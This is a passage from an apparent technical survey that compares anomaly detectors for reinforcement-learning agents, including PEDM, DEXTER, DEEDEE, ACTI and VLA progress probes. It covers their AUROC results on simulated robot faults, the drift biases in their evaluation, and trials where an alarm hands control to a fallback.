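| Dropout | 0.780 (force a quarter as strong) | 0.727 (gravity 5 times as strong) |

Since these are the best results from dozens of altered versions, a typical result would be lower. For example, the ensemble reached only 0.833 on Cartpole with ten times normal gravity. It varied least between trials in both tasks but was the weakest method on the pendulum. Dropout scored highest on the pendulum, but its uncertainty exceeded the alarm threshold mid-episode even in the normal environment.

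Stronger gravity doesn't make any single state look different, so a detector that scores only individual states can detect the change only after it has led the agent into states that training did not cover. If the policy compensates well enough to stay among familiar states, the score stays low. Missing the change matters little if the agent still completes its task, but the detector can't give a warning before the agent reaches unfamiliar states.

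Shared layers can also hide a change from the detector. If the hidden layers produce the same features for frosty and dry ground, every head receives the same input in both cases, so the variance is the same. Separately trained networks might still react to the frost, because training never determined how each should respond to it.

### Distance from familiar features

Variance among networks is an indirect measure of how unfamiliar a state is. A more direct approach is to record the policy's internal features during training and measure how far a new feature vector f is from them. The *Mahalanobis distance* D does this while allowing for the normal spread of the features:

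D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average feature vector in training. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each feature and how features vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

With several features, the distance also accounts for unusual combinations. Suppose one of the robot's features follows its speed and another the length of its stride. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A state with the features (2, 2) is fast with long strides, and its D² is 4.2. A state with the features (2, −2) is just as far from the average in ordinary distance, but it combines high speed with short strides, so its D² is 80. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of normal states have a D² below 9.2, so one can set a threshold without examples of anomalies.

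In *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) presented MDX, a detector based on this distance. They reported that it was effective in classical control tasks, Atari games and driving scenarios.

The Gaussian assumption is convenient but often wrong. If a robot spends half its time walking and half standing still, its features may form two clusters. The overall mean then lies between them, where there is no normal data, yet a state at that mean gets the lowest possible anomaly score. Fitting a separate mean and covariance to each cluster reduces this problem. Outliers in the training data can also inflate Σ, which lowers the scores of real anomalies. Robust versions of the distance limit this effect by estimating μ and Σ from the most consistent part of the data.

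Even with a perfect fit, the Mahalanobis distance can't detect a change in dynamics if each individual state still looks ordinary. Haider and colleagues tested a detector that scores raw states by their likelihood under a Gaussian distribution, which ranks them the same way as the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.69 on severe changes in the dynamics of four simulated tasks. MDX might do better, but it would have the same limitation.

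### Errors in predicting the next state

A transition detector predicts the next state and scores the prediction error. An early example in RL is the *recurrent implicit quantile network* (RIQN), which Danesh and Fern introduced in 2021. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, it uses all the states so far to predict several future ones and compares them with the states that follow. The version that Haider and colleagues tested scores the average absolute error over the n dimensions of the state:

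score = (1/n) Σ |ŝ_i − s_i|

Here ŝ is the predicted state and s the observed one. Danesh and Fern reported average AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.95 for faulty observations in seven simulated tasks. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce these results and measured only 0.42 to 0.67 on severe changes in dynamics. The difference may come partly from the kind of fault and partly from the implementation.

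RIQN predicts from states alone. If the robot suddenly pushes harder, it will speed up, and a predictor without access to the torques may be surprised by this even on dry ground. Haider and colleagues therefore gave their own detector the action as well. Their *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy in the normal environment and record its transitions. They used 50 episodes per task, 45 of them for training the models.
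2. Train five networks on different random samples of these transitions. From a state and an action, each network predicts the mean μ and variance σ² of every dimension of the next state.
3. During use, draw 200 possible next states from each network's prediction, which gives 1,000 samples in total.
4. Compare each sample with the observed next state and use the smallest error as the anomaly score.

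In symbols, with ŝ_j as the j-th sample:

score = min_j (1/n) Σ_i (ŝ_{j,i} − s_i)²

The networks learn their variances by minimizing ½ log σ² + (s − μ)²/(2σ²) for each dimension. Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for an error in the second term, but the first term penalizes large variances to keep the network from predicting them everywhere. The predicted variance represents randomness in the environment, while differences between the five networks' predictions reflect their lack of data.

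Because the detector uses the minimum score across the networks, one good prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. If four networks extrapolate badly in a rare but harmless state, the fifth can still prevent a false alarm. However, one network with a very wide prediction can hide a real anomaly. The minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum in all of the tests by Haider and colleagues.

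They also note that with enough samples the minimum approaches zero even for anomalies. In the earlier example, the model predicted 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reading was 0.8. Among 1,000 samples from that prediction, about one should fall within 0.01 of the reading, which would give a score of only about 0.0001. A reading of 0.5 would still score thousands of times lower, so the anomaly would still rank higher, but the absolute difference between the two scores would be small. The problem is less serious with many dimensions, because a sample rarely matches the outcome in all of them. Haider and colleagues did not encounter it in their tasks, where states had between 5 and 23 dimensions.

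PEDM was tested on Cartpole, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and two robot-arm tasks, Reacher and Pusher. In each of 100 episodes per fault, a change began at a random time and lasted until the end. The changes altered the mass of the body, scaled or shifted the actions, added noise to them, or applied an external force. For severe changes, PEDM had average AUROCs of 0.96 on Cartpole, 0.93 on HalfCheetah, 0.90 on Reacher and 0.85 on Pusher. For minor changes of about 1%, its AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.58.

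The Cartpole result shows the benefit of including the action. The trained policy corrected for even the severe changes and lost only 2% of its reward, so the states still resembled those seen in training. Three detectors that scored states by their density or by how easily they could be isolated did no better than chance. PEDM detected that the actions no longer had their usual effects. However, Haider and colleagues' criterion is that a detector should raise an alarm when the policy's performance suffers, and here performance hardly suffered. An operator would have to decide whether an early warning justifies interrupting a robot that is still performing well.

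Scores based on state density were also unreliable at the start of each episode. In Cartpole and Pusher, the agent first moves into a stable position and then remains there. The opening movement is only a small part of the training data, so its states look rarer than those after the fault. As a result, some detectors gave normal steps higher anomaly scores than anomalous ones, with AUROCs as low as 0.23 for minor changes. PEDM is less sensitive to this because an opening movement can be rare and still be easy to predict.

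Haider and colleagues also tried scoring the variance among PEDM's samples instead of their error. This is close to the approach of Sedlmeier and colleagues, except that the networks predict next states rather than returns. On severe changes, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance among samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
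| Smallest prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

They suspect that the networks often make similar, confident and wrong predictions in altered conditions. We should expect this when the dynamics change but the state and action remain familiar. Suppose the robot puts its foot down in the usual posture, but on ice. All five networks have seen many such steps on dry ground, so they agree that the foot will grip. More data from dry ground would only make them agree more closely. The error becomes visible once the foot slips.

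PEDM also needs a threshold for raising alarms, and Haider and colleagues tried setting one from the errors in five normal episodes. They measured the result with the F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most anomalous steps and most of its alarms are correct. Setting the threshold at the highest normal error gave F1 scores of 0.92 on Cartpole and 0.82 on Reacher, but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps rather than 150 or 200, so the normal data contained more extreme errors and the threshold was too high. Using the average normal error raised the F1 score on HalfCheetah to 0.83 but lowered it to 0.62 on Cartpole. The conformal method of Prashant and colleagues instead sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of the normal errors.

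PEDM has more trouble detecting slow faults. On a benchmark of sensor faults, its AUROC was at least 0.87 in every task for Gaussian noise, sensor shutdown and calibration failure, but between 0.57 and 0.87 in six of the seven tasks for gradual sensor drift. If a speed sensor drifts by a thousandth of a unit per step, each new reading is almost exactly what the model predicts from the previous one, even though the sensor is wrong by a full unit after a thousand steps. Gradual drift hardly affected the reward in most tasks, so missing it may have done little harm in those tasks.

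### Windows of recent readings

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) for faults that show up in a series of readings rather than in one step. In their main tests, agents trained with independent random noise at every step. Partway through each test episode, the noise Y became correlated over time:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

The term ε_t is random noise drawn anew at each step. When φ is close to 1, each error resembles the one before it. A second version linked each error to the one two steps earlier. The overall noise level was kept constant so that only the pattern of the noise would change.

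DEXTER takes the last ten values of each state dimension and calculates 794 statistics from them, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An *isolation forest* for each dimension turns these statistics into an anomaly score, and DEXTER averages the scores across dimensions.

An isolation forest consists of many random trees built from normal data. Each tree repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the data at a random value. A point far from the others is usually isolated after a few splits, while a point in a dense region takes many. The standard score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the point and c is the typical number for a dataset of that size. With 256 training points, c is about 10, so a point isolated after an average of 4 splits scores about 0.76, and one that needs 10 scores about 0.5.

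In the simplest test, the observation was pure noise. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 when the noise was correlated over one step and 0.83 when it was correlated over two steps, while PEDM was at chance level with 0.51 and 0.50. When Nasvytis and colleagues added the noise to sensor readings in Cartpole and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum task, DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.99. It scored only between 0.51 and 0.70 when the noise disturbed the state itself in Reacher.

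They also combined DEXTER with *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), a method from statistics that adds up small deviations until they justify an alarm. If A_t is the current anomaly score and Ā is the average score on normal data, the running total is:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

Suppose normal scores vary between 0.4 and 0.6 with an average of 0.5, and a fault raises the average to 0.53. No single score stands out, but the running total of the differences from 0.5 grows by about 0.03 per step and reaches a threshold of 0.3 after about ten steps. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long normal period from delaying a later alarm. For the noise-only observations, this version raised an alarm after an average of 20 steps with one-step correlation and 28 with two-step correlation.

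The published pseudocode sets the threshold from totals calculated on normal episodes without the reset to zero, but the deployed detector does reset. Totals with the reset are never lower and are often higher, so the false-alarm rate may exceed the intended 1% of episodes, unless the actual code differs from the pseudocode.

DEXTER is slow to detect abrupt faults because its window first has to fill with altered readings. PEDM with CUSUM took between 1 and 3 steps on average to detect severe changes in Cartpole. DEXTER with CUSUM averaged at least 50 steps, and for one fault it averaged 200, the full length of the episode. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

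On Cartpole, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 for minor changes in dynamics but only 0.55 to 0.71 for severe ones. This is hard to explain as fault detection, since severe changes should be easier to detect. The timing of the faults may be part of the reason. Anomalous steps always come later in the episode than normal ones, so a score that tends to rise during an episode gives an AUROC above 0.5 even if the fault has no effect on it. This could explain the high AUROCs for minor changes, but not the lower ones for severe changes.

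### Two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari and her co-authors asked how many of DEXTER's statistics are necessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep its windows and isolation forests but use only two features for each state dimension. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other compares the latest reading x₁₀ with the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x₁₀ − x_i)²

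The similarity k is highest when all ten readings are equal and falls towards zero as the earlier readings differ more from the latest one. The constants s and σ control its scale and sensitivity. The algorithm calculates both features from the same ten readings, although the paper's abstract describes an average over the episode and a comparison with a summary of the training data.

These features can detect correlated noise, although neither measures correlation directly. Aljaafari and colleagues have not established why, but arithmetic gives part of the answer. Suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the mean of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.32. If φ is 0.95, neighboring errors usually have the same sign, and the standard deviation of the mean rises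 to 0.92. The sum d falls from about 18 to about 4 on average, because successive readings are closer together.

Aljaafari and colleagues claim that DEEDEE uses about 600 times less computation than strong baselines and is about 5 percentage points more accurate. In their timing test, DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, PEDM in 4 minutes and DEXTER in 20 minutes. The factor of 600 roughly fits the comparison with DEXTER, but DEEDEE trained only about 110 times faster than PEDM. These times cover training, and a robot's designers may care more about how long each score takes to calculate during use.

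The accuracy figure is for AUROC and also depends on the comparison. DEEDEE's average AUROC was 5 points higher than DEXTER's for correlated noise in the observations and 9 points higher for correlated noise in the state, but 3 points lower for the changes in dynamics from the benchmark by Haider and colleagues. Over all 44 settings, DEEDEE averaged about 2.6 points higher than DEXTER.

Some of the scores for changed dynamics are suspiciously uniform. In Reacher, DEEDEE scored 0.72 for both a shift in the actions and a change in body mass, whether minor or severe. A severe change should be easier to detect than a minor one, so the score may partly reflect how far the episode has progressed, as with DEXTER.

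Aljaafari and colleagues also tested each feature alone. The similarity feature performed close to chance on changes in dynamics in Reacher, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55, but nearly as well as the full detector on some kinds of correlated noise. The mean alone was more consistent but usually performed worse than the full detector.

DEXTER and DEEDEE process each state dimension separately and leave out actions. On ice, a robot's torques and speed may each stay within their usual ranges while the relation between them changes. A detector has to score torque and speed together to find that change, since a longer window of speeds alone would not reveal it.

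### Progress through a task

A detector can also check whether the agent is making progress on its task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the pear onto the plate", and output movements for a robot. The paper uses π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned on demonstrations of simulated household and tabletop tasks. The model learned these tasks by imitation rather than from rewards, but detecting unfamiliar conditions is a similar problem.

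They define task progress as the fraction of the task that remains, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. To read this quantity from the network, they trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal features, on successful demonstrations. The detector compares the probe's estimate τ with the fraction that should remain after t steps, given the usual duration T of the task:

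V(t) = τ − (1 − t/T)

Suppose a task usually takes 200 steps. After 50 steps, the estimate is 0.75, as expected. If the camera image then blurs and the robot stops making progress, the estimate may still be 0.75 after 100 steps, when it should be 0.50, so V is 0.25. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the detector would have reacted about 40 steps after the robot stalled.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the progress detector on six tasks with noise, color shifts, blur or an obstruction in the camera images. They compared it with SAFE, a family of detectors that learn from labeled examples of normal and anomalous runs. To test SAFE on unfamiliar faults, they trained it on two kinds of image fault and tested it on the other two. They trained the progress detector only on normal runs. It had an AUROC of 0.871 for single replanning steps (the moments when the model produces a new series of movements)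 and 0.960 for whole episodes. The better SAFE detector reached 0.844 and 0.894. The advantage on single steps is small compared with the variation between choices of held-out faults.

The ranking changed when the test used held-out tasks instead. The progress detector scored 0.833 for single steps and 0.851 for episodes, while the better SAFE detector scored 0.935 and 0.917. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.986 on the tasks used to fit it but 0.859 on the others, which suggests that it had largely learned what those tasks looked like.

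Progress here means elapsed time in successful demonstrations, so a robot that works slowly but correctly can trigger an alarm. The detector also needs each task's usual duration as an input. All the quantitative tests used simulated robots and models from one family, so we don't know how well the method would work on a real robot or with another architecture.

The probe can also miss a robot that is making steady progress on the wrong task. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction but kept the images the same, the probe's estimate barely changed, because it had learned to rely on the images and ignore the instruction. In a separate test, they told the robot to fetch a different fruit from the one it usually fetched in that scene, and it reached for the usual fruit in all ten episodes. A detector using this probe would probably register normal progress in such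 a case.

Another probe was trained on features from a deeper layer to predict no progress when the instruction didn't match the demonstration. This probe did respond to the changed instruction, so the deeper features contained information about the mismatch. But it tracked progress much less accurately in normal runs, with an R² (share of variation explained) of 0.33, compared with 0.95 for the original probe. The new probe was not tested as a detector.

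## Controlled comparisons of detectors

Most of the scores reported so far come from the detectors' designers, and each group chose its own environments, faults and thresholds. A higher AUROC may therefore mean a better detector or only an easier test. Two 2026 studies by one team compare many detectors on the same data and try to remove some common causes of inflated scores.

### Nine faults in one task

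In the first study, OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors in LunarLander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land gently by firing one of three engines, or none, at each step. Eight numbers describe the spacecraft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. The same trained policy controlled the spacecraft in every episode. The team trained the detectors on 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps, then tested them on 20 episodes per fault. Each fault began at step 166 and lasted until the end of the episode.

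Five of the nine faults altered the observations from a normal flight after it was recorded. They added random noise, set random readings to zero, shuffled some readings in time, moved all readings to a new range, or replaced each observation with one up to ten steps old. The other four faults acted on the simulator during the flight. One made an engine command stick, and the other three made every change in the state larger than normal, either immediately, gradually over 200 steps, or only when the main engine fired.

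In the altered recordings, the policy had received the correct observations, so the lander flew normally. A real lander with a noisy tilt sensor would react to the noise and might get into unusual positions, which would give a detector more evidence of the fault. The sensor-fault tests therefore measure only how visible the fault is in the data, without its effects on behavior.

### Scores that rise without a fault

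A detector's score can change during a normal episode because the task changes. For example, contact with the ground is harder to predict than free flight, so a model's prediction errors may grow as the lander touches down. The usual AUROC compares steps before and after the fault within one episode, so such a rise can increase it even if the fault didn't cause the rise. Even a detector that used only the step number as its score would get a perfect AUROC of 1, because every step after the fault has a higher number than every step before it.

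To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free episodes and labeled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous. A detector without drift should have an AUROC of 0.5. The *Lyapunov detector*, which estimates how quickly similar stretches of a trajectory grow apart, had an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM and four other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. A detector based on the density of states had an AUROC of 0.376, so its anomaly scores tended to fall during an episode, which would make it look worse than it is.

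*Matched-time evaluation* removes this bias. For each faulty run, the team also ran the same starting seed without the fault, then calculated the AUROC between the two runs' scores after step 166. The step-number detector would produce identical scores for both runs, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Averaged over the nine faults, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent success came from drift. PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

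A simpler correction would subtract the AUROC on fault-free episodes from the raw AUROC and add 0.5. This would put PEDM at about 0.76, well below its matched-time score. However, an AUROC can't exceed 1, so if a detector's scores already drift upwards without a fault, a fault can raise its AUROC only a little, and subtraction penalizes it too much.

Matched-time evaluation prevents drift from making a useless detector look good, but drift can still make a useful detector look worse, because the evaluation pools all the steps after the onset. For example, if the normal score climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over those steps and a fault adds 1 to each, every faulty score is higher than the normal run's score at the same step, yet the AUROC is only about 0.60.

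### Which faults are hard to find

For each fault, the table below shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC. The false-alarm rate is for a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps. The delay is for the detector's own threshold and can't exceed 334 steps, the time left after the fault begins.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
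| Random noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings moved to a new range | Density of states | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Larger changes in state | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck engine command | Density of states | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradually larger changes | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
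| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Larger changes under main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The time-series detector computes statistics over a window of recent readings, much as DEXTER does. It detects sensor noise, missing readings and shuffled readings almost perfectly. No detector is best on every fault. The density detector leads on two faults but averages only 0.730 over all nine.

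These figures also depend on how strong the faults are. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged state changes by different amounts, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 for changes 15% larger than normal to 0.927 (the figure in the table) for changes 2.2 times as large as normal. A fault that looks fairly easy to detect in the table may therefore be hard to detect in a milder form.

The stuck engine shows that a detector can raise a correct alarm without identifying the cause. The detectors received the policy's command, not the one the engine carried out, so they could not observe the fault directly. But the lander soon flew off course, and the density detector flagged its state as unusual. By then the matched normal run was following a different path, so the AUROC measures how visible the fault's consequences were.

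With delayed observations, even the sequence of old readings is normal, so a detector can find the fault only from the mismatch between those readings and the current actions. This mismatch is small when the lander barely moves, because a reading from ten steps ago is then almost the same as the current one. If the two were identical, no detector could find the fault. A real delay might be easier to notice, because the policy would act on outdated readings and could start to overcorrect.

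The labeling is another likely cause of the low score for the last fault. The changes in state are larger than normal only when the main engine fires, but the benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous. Suppose the engine fires on 30% of those steps. A detector that scores single transitions could rank all of them above every normal step and still do no better than chance on the remaining 70%. Its AUROC would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. PEDM's 0.636 may therefore be closer to the best possible score for such a detector than it appears. A detector that averages over several steps could do better.

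### A good ranking with late alarms

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise its alarms too late to be useful. The averages over all nine faults show how far ranking and timing can differ:

| Detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density of states | 0.730 | 163 |
| Disagreement among predictors | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing the state) | 0.705 | 130 |
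| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM has the best AUROC, but its alarms are the slowest because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the largest error in a held-out set of normal transitions. Suppose normal errors in that set mostly lie between 1 and 3, but one hard landing produces an error of 50. A fault that triples the usual errors raises them to between 3 and 9, which gives an AUROC close to 1 but no alarm, because the errors stay far below the threshold of 50. When the enlarged state changes applied only under the main engine, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

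Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the normal scores as their threshold. The differences in delay therefore reflect the choice of threshold as well as the detectors. A lower threshold would have shortened PEDM's delay but caused more false alarms.

Short delays can also be misleading. A detector that raised an alarm on a random 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 95 steps in this test. CUSUM was the fastest detector for the main-engine fault, with a delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC for that fault was 0.470, so its alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault began. A delay is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Even then, we can't tell from it whether the alarm would have prevented an accident, because nothing in the benchmark responds to alarms.

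### A stricter test in six environments

OOD-RL-Bench used one environment and one policy, so its ranking might not hold elsewhere. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. It repeated the whole procedure for each of the ten policies trained in each environment. Episodes from the same policy resemble one another, so the statistical tests treated each policy, rather than each episode, as one observation.

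The team also fixed the strength of the faults before running any detector, because researchers who choose strengths after seeing the scores may unintentionally favor their own detector. They first ran each fault at many strengths with a pilot policy and measured only how much it altered the data. They kept a fault only if stronger settings reliably had larger effects and at least five distinct levels were available. They also excluded faults that made the simulation unstable, or whose triggering action was too rare or too common.

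Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. Only four faults passed in all six environments: random noise, readings set to zero, readings moved to a new range, and stuck actuators. The plan had required at least six such faults per environment, but the team lowered the minimum to four after seeing the entry results and before testing the detectors. The main results are averages over these four faults, at five strengths each.

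### How ACTI works

The study's new detector, ACTI, uses two models of the environment. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The backward model receives the next state and the same action, and predicts the state that came before. Both predictions have a Gaussian distribution around them, so each model assigns a likelihood to the transition that took place. ACTI compares the two:

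i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

Here q_f is the forward likelihood and q_r the backward one. The idea comes from statistical physics, where researchers measure how irreversible a process is by comparing it with its time-reversed version. A large forward error alone is ambiguous, because it may indicate either a fault or a part of the task that is always hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues hoped that if a normal transition was hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty would cancel in the difference.

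The second stage compares i_t with its normal value at the same time step:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from 20 normal episodes. If i_t at step 300 normally has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then values of 3 and 1 both give a z of 2. Counting deviations in both directions was essential. In Breakout, the signed difference had an AUROC of 0.491, while the absolute deviation reached 0.922.

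Finally, ACTI averages the last 20 values of z. If i_t is Gaussian, z has a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on normal data. A fault that raises the mean to 1.2 is hard to detect from a single step. But the average of 20 independent values has a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same increase is three standard deviations.

Calibrating each time step separately works best when episodes start similarly and follow a similar schedule. A robot that walks around a building all day has no typical "step 300", so its designers would have to calibrate on something else, such as the phase of its stride.

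### What produces ACTI's advantage

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors. The table includes a version without actions and a selection of the others.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15% | 18 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 |
| Forward prediction error, one model | 0.911 | 24% | 12 |
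| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22% | 39 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53 |
| Density of states | 0.715 | 61% | 47 |
| Lyapunov | 0.630 | 83% | 225 |

ACTI's advantage over PEDM was largest for the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. For the strongest faults, their scores were within about 0.02 of each other. ACTI takes 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 microseconds for PEDM. DEXTER takes 18 milliseconds in a typical environment and 117 milliseconds in the slowest. Our walking robot acts every 20 milliseconds, so DEXTER would barely keep up in the typical case.

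To test whether the backward model helped, Mittag and colleagues also evaluated *ACTI-Forward*, which uses only the forward likelihood but has the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also raised its alarms about two steps sooner and did slightly better on a measure of how many alarms are correct. The backward model thus brought no measurable benefit, and they recommend ACTI-Forward instead. One explanation they suggest is that calibration already removes the normal difficulty of each step, leaving little for the backward model to cancel.

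Averaging over time made a much larger difference. At medium fault strength, extending the window from 1 step to 20 raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its delay from 2 steps to 6. Calibrating each time step separately, rather than all steps together, raised AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps. ACTI's AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's, a gap about as large as the gain from averaging alone. The study doesn't report results for PEDM with the same averaging and calibration, and adding them might close the gap.

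The benefit of including actions was also small. In a pilot with one policy and the usual comparison within each episode, including them seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matched-time evaluation and ten policies per environment, the gain was only 0.010. Both the scoring and the number of policies changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the pilot's inflated figure.

PEDM's use of actions looked like a major strength in earlier tests, so a gain of 0.010 may seem low. Mittag and colleagues point out that a trained policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state. A model can therefore learn what usually follows a state without being given the action. They expect larger gains for policies that behave more randomly.

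The delays in this study are much shorter than those in OOD-RL-Bench, where PEDM took 272 steps, but nearly all thresholds here allow false alarms on about 5% of normal steps. Random, independent alarms at this rate would give an average delay of about 19 steps, so ACTI's 11-step delay is less impressive than it looks. This comparison is rough because averaging makes false alarms cluster, with longer gaps between clusters.

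### What the average leaves out

Of the four faults in the main average, three are altered recordings and the fourth is a stuck actuator, so none changes the physics of the environment. They were also among the easier faults in OOD-RL-Bench, where the best detector scored at least 0.919 on each. The two hardest faults there, observation delay and dynamics that change only under certain actions, failed the entry test in four of the six environments. ACTI's score of 0.958 is therefore little evidence of how well it detects the faults that most need a better detector.

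Delays failed because a longer delay did not always alter the data more. One possible reason is that a running robot repeats its stride, so a reading from one full stride ago resembles the current one more than a reading from half a stride ago. The enlarged state changes made the simulation unstable in all three robot environments, whether they began suddenly or gradually.

Mittag and colleagues report the remaining 15 combinations separately. ACTI lost its lead on LunarLander's four additional faults, where it and PEDM both averaged about 0.79. PEDM detected observation delay better there, with 0.733 against about 0.68. For dynamics that change only under certain actions, no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot, but ACTI reached 0.894 in Breakout, compared with 0.600 for PEDM. Averaging may have helped ACTI here by carrying evidence over to steps without a visible fault.

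Including the action can help a detector notice delayed observations. In LunarLander, ACTI without actions scored 0.517 on this fault, close to chance, because a series of old readings still follows the normal dynamics. Including the action raised the score by about 0.16, compared with an average gain of 0.010. The action adds little when the observed state implies it, but under a delay the observed state no longer does. An engineer who dropped actions because of the small average gain would lose the only information that reveals this fault.

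Both studies have other limits. Every fault was artificial, began at a chosen step and occurred alone, whereas a real robot might have a worn joint and a dirty camera at the same time. The same team built the benchmark, designed ACTI and ran the tests. To its credit, the team chose the three main comparisons before seeing any detector's results and published a control that undermined its own idea.

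### Evidence from other groups

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have replicated either study. The closest independent evidence comes from Nasvytis and colleagues, who tested PEDM in 2024 with the usual comparison within each episode. PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.90 for nine of ten severe changes in dynamics. For noise that became correlated over time, it averaged between 0.51 and 0.59, depending on where they added the noise. This supports the finding that PEDM detects some faults much better than others. But neither of the 2026 studies includes correlated noise, so we don't know how well ACTI would detect it.

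Aljaafari and colleagues found that DEEDEE scored higher than PEDM in 23 of their 24 tests with correlated noise. The PEDM and DEXTER scores in those tests are identical to those in the 2024 paper, and the two papers share an author, so this is not an independent replication. Both papers compare steps before and after the fault, so drift could have affected their results. However, when Mittag and colleagues checked fault-free episodes, DEXTER was among the seven detectors that showed no significant drift. Drift is therefore a less likely explanation for DEXTER's high scores on minor faults in Cartpole, although Cartpole was not one of the six environments they checked.

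The 2024 data also includes an independent example of a detector that ranked well but raised alarms late. In Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 or more for four of the five severe changes. With CUSUM deciding when to raise an alarm, it took an average of 53 steps to detect one of these changes and more than 190 to detect each of the other three, in episodes of about 200 steps. DEXTER with CUSUM detected those three changes after 53 to 66 steps, although its AUROCs for them were only 0.66 to 0.69.

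## Trials in which an alarm hands over control

The benchmarks described so far record when a detector raises an alarm, but nothing happens in response. To find out whether detection makes an agent safer, researchers have to let the alarm transfer control to a fallback, such as a slower controller, a simple rule or a human expert. The outcome depends on the fallback as well as the detector, because an early alarm doesn't help if the fallback can't cope with the situation either.

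### Alarms that come in time

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) examined how many accidents a detector could help prevent. Their policy controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: a larger box, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere, a box placed near the edge of the table, and a box sliding at a constant speed. They called an episode safety-critical if the object dropped from more than 10 cm.

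This happened in none of the normal episodes and in 198 of the 500 altered ones. Danger and failure did not always coincide. The arm delivered the heavy box in 82 episodes and dropped it in 30, so it dropped the box and still completed the task in at least 12.

One study tested three detectors: a recurrent network that predicts several future states, a method that compares each state with the nearest states in the training data, and PEDM. Each detector's threshold accepted 99% of normal validation data. When every step in an altered environment counted as unknown, each detector had an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90.

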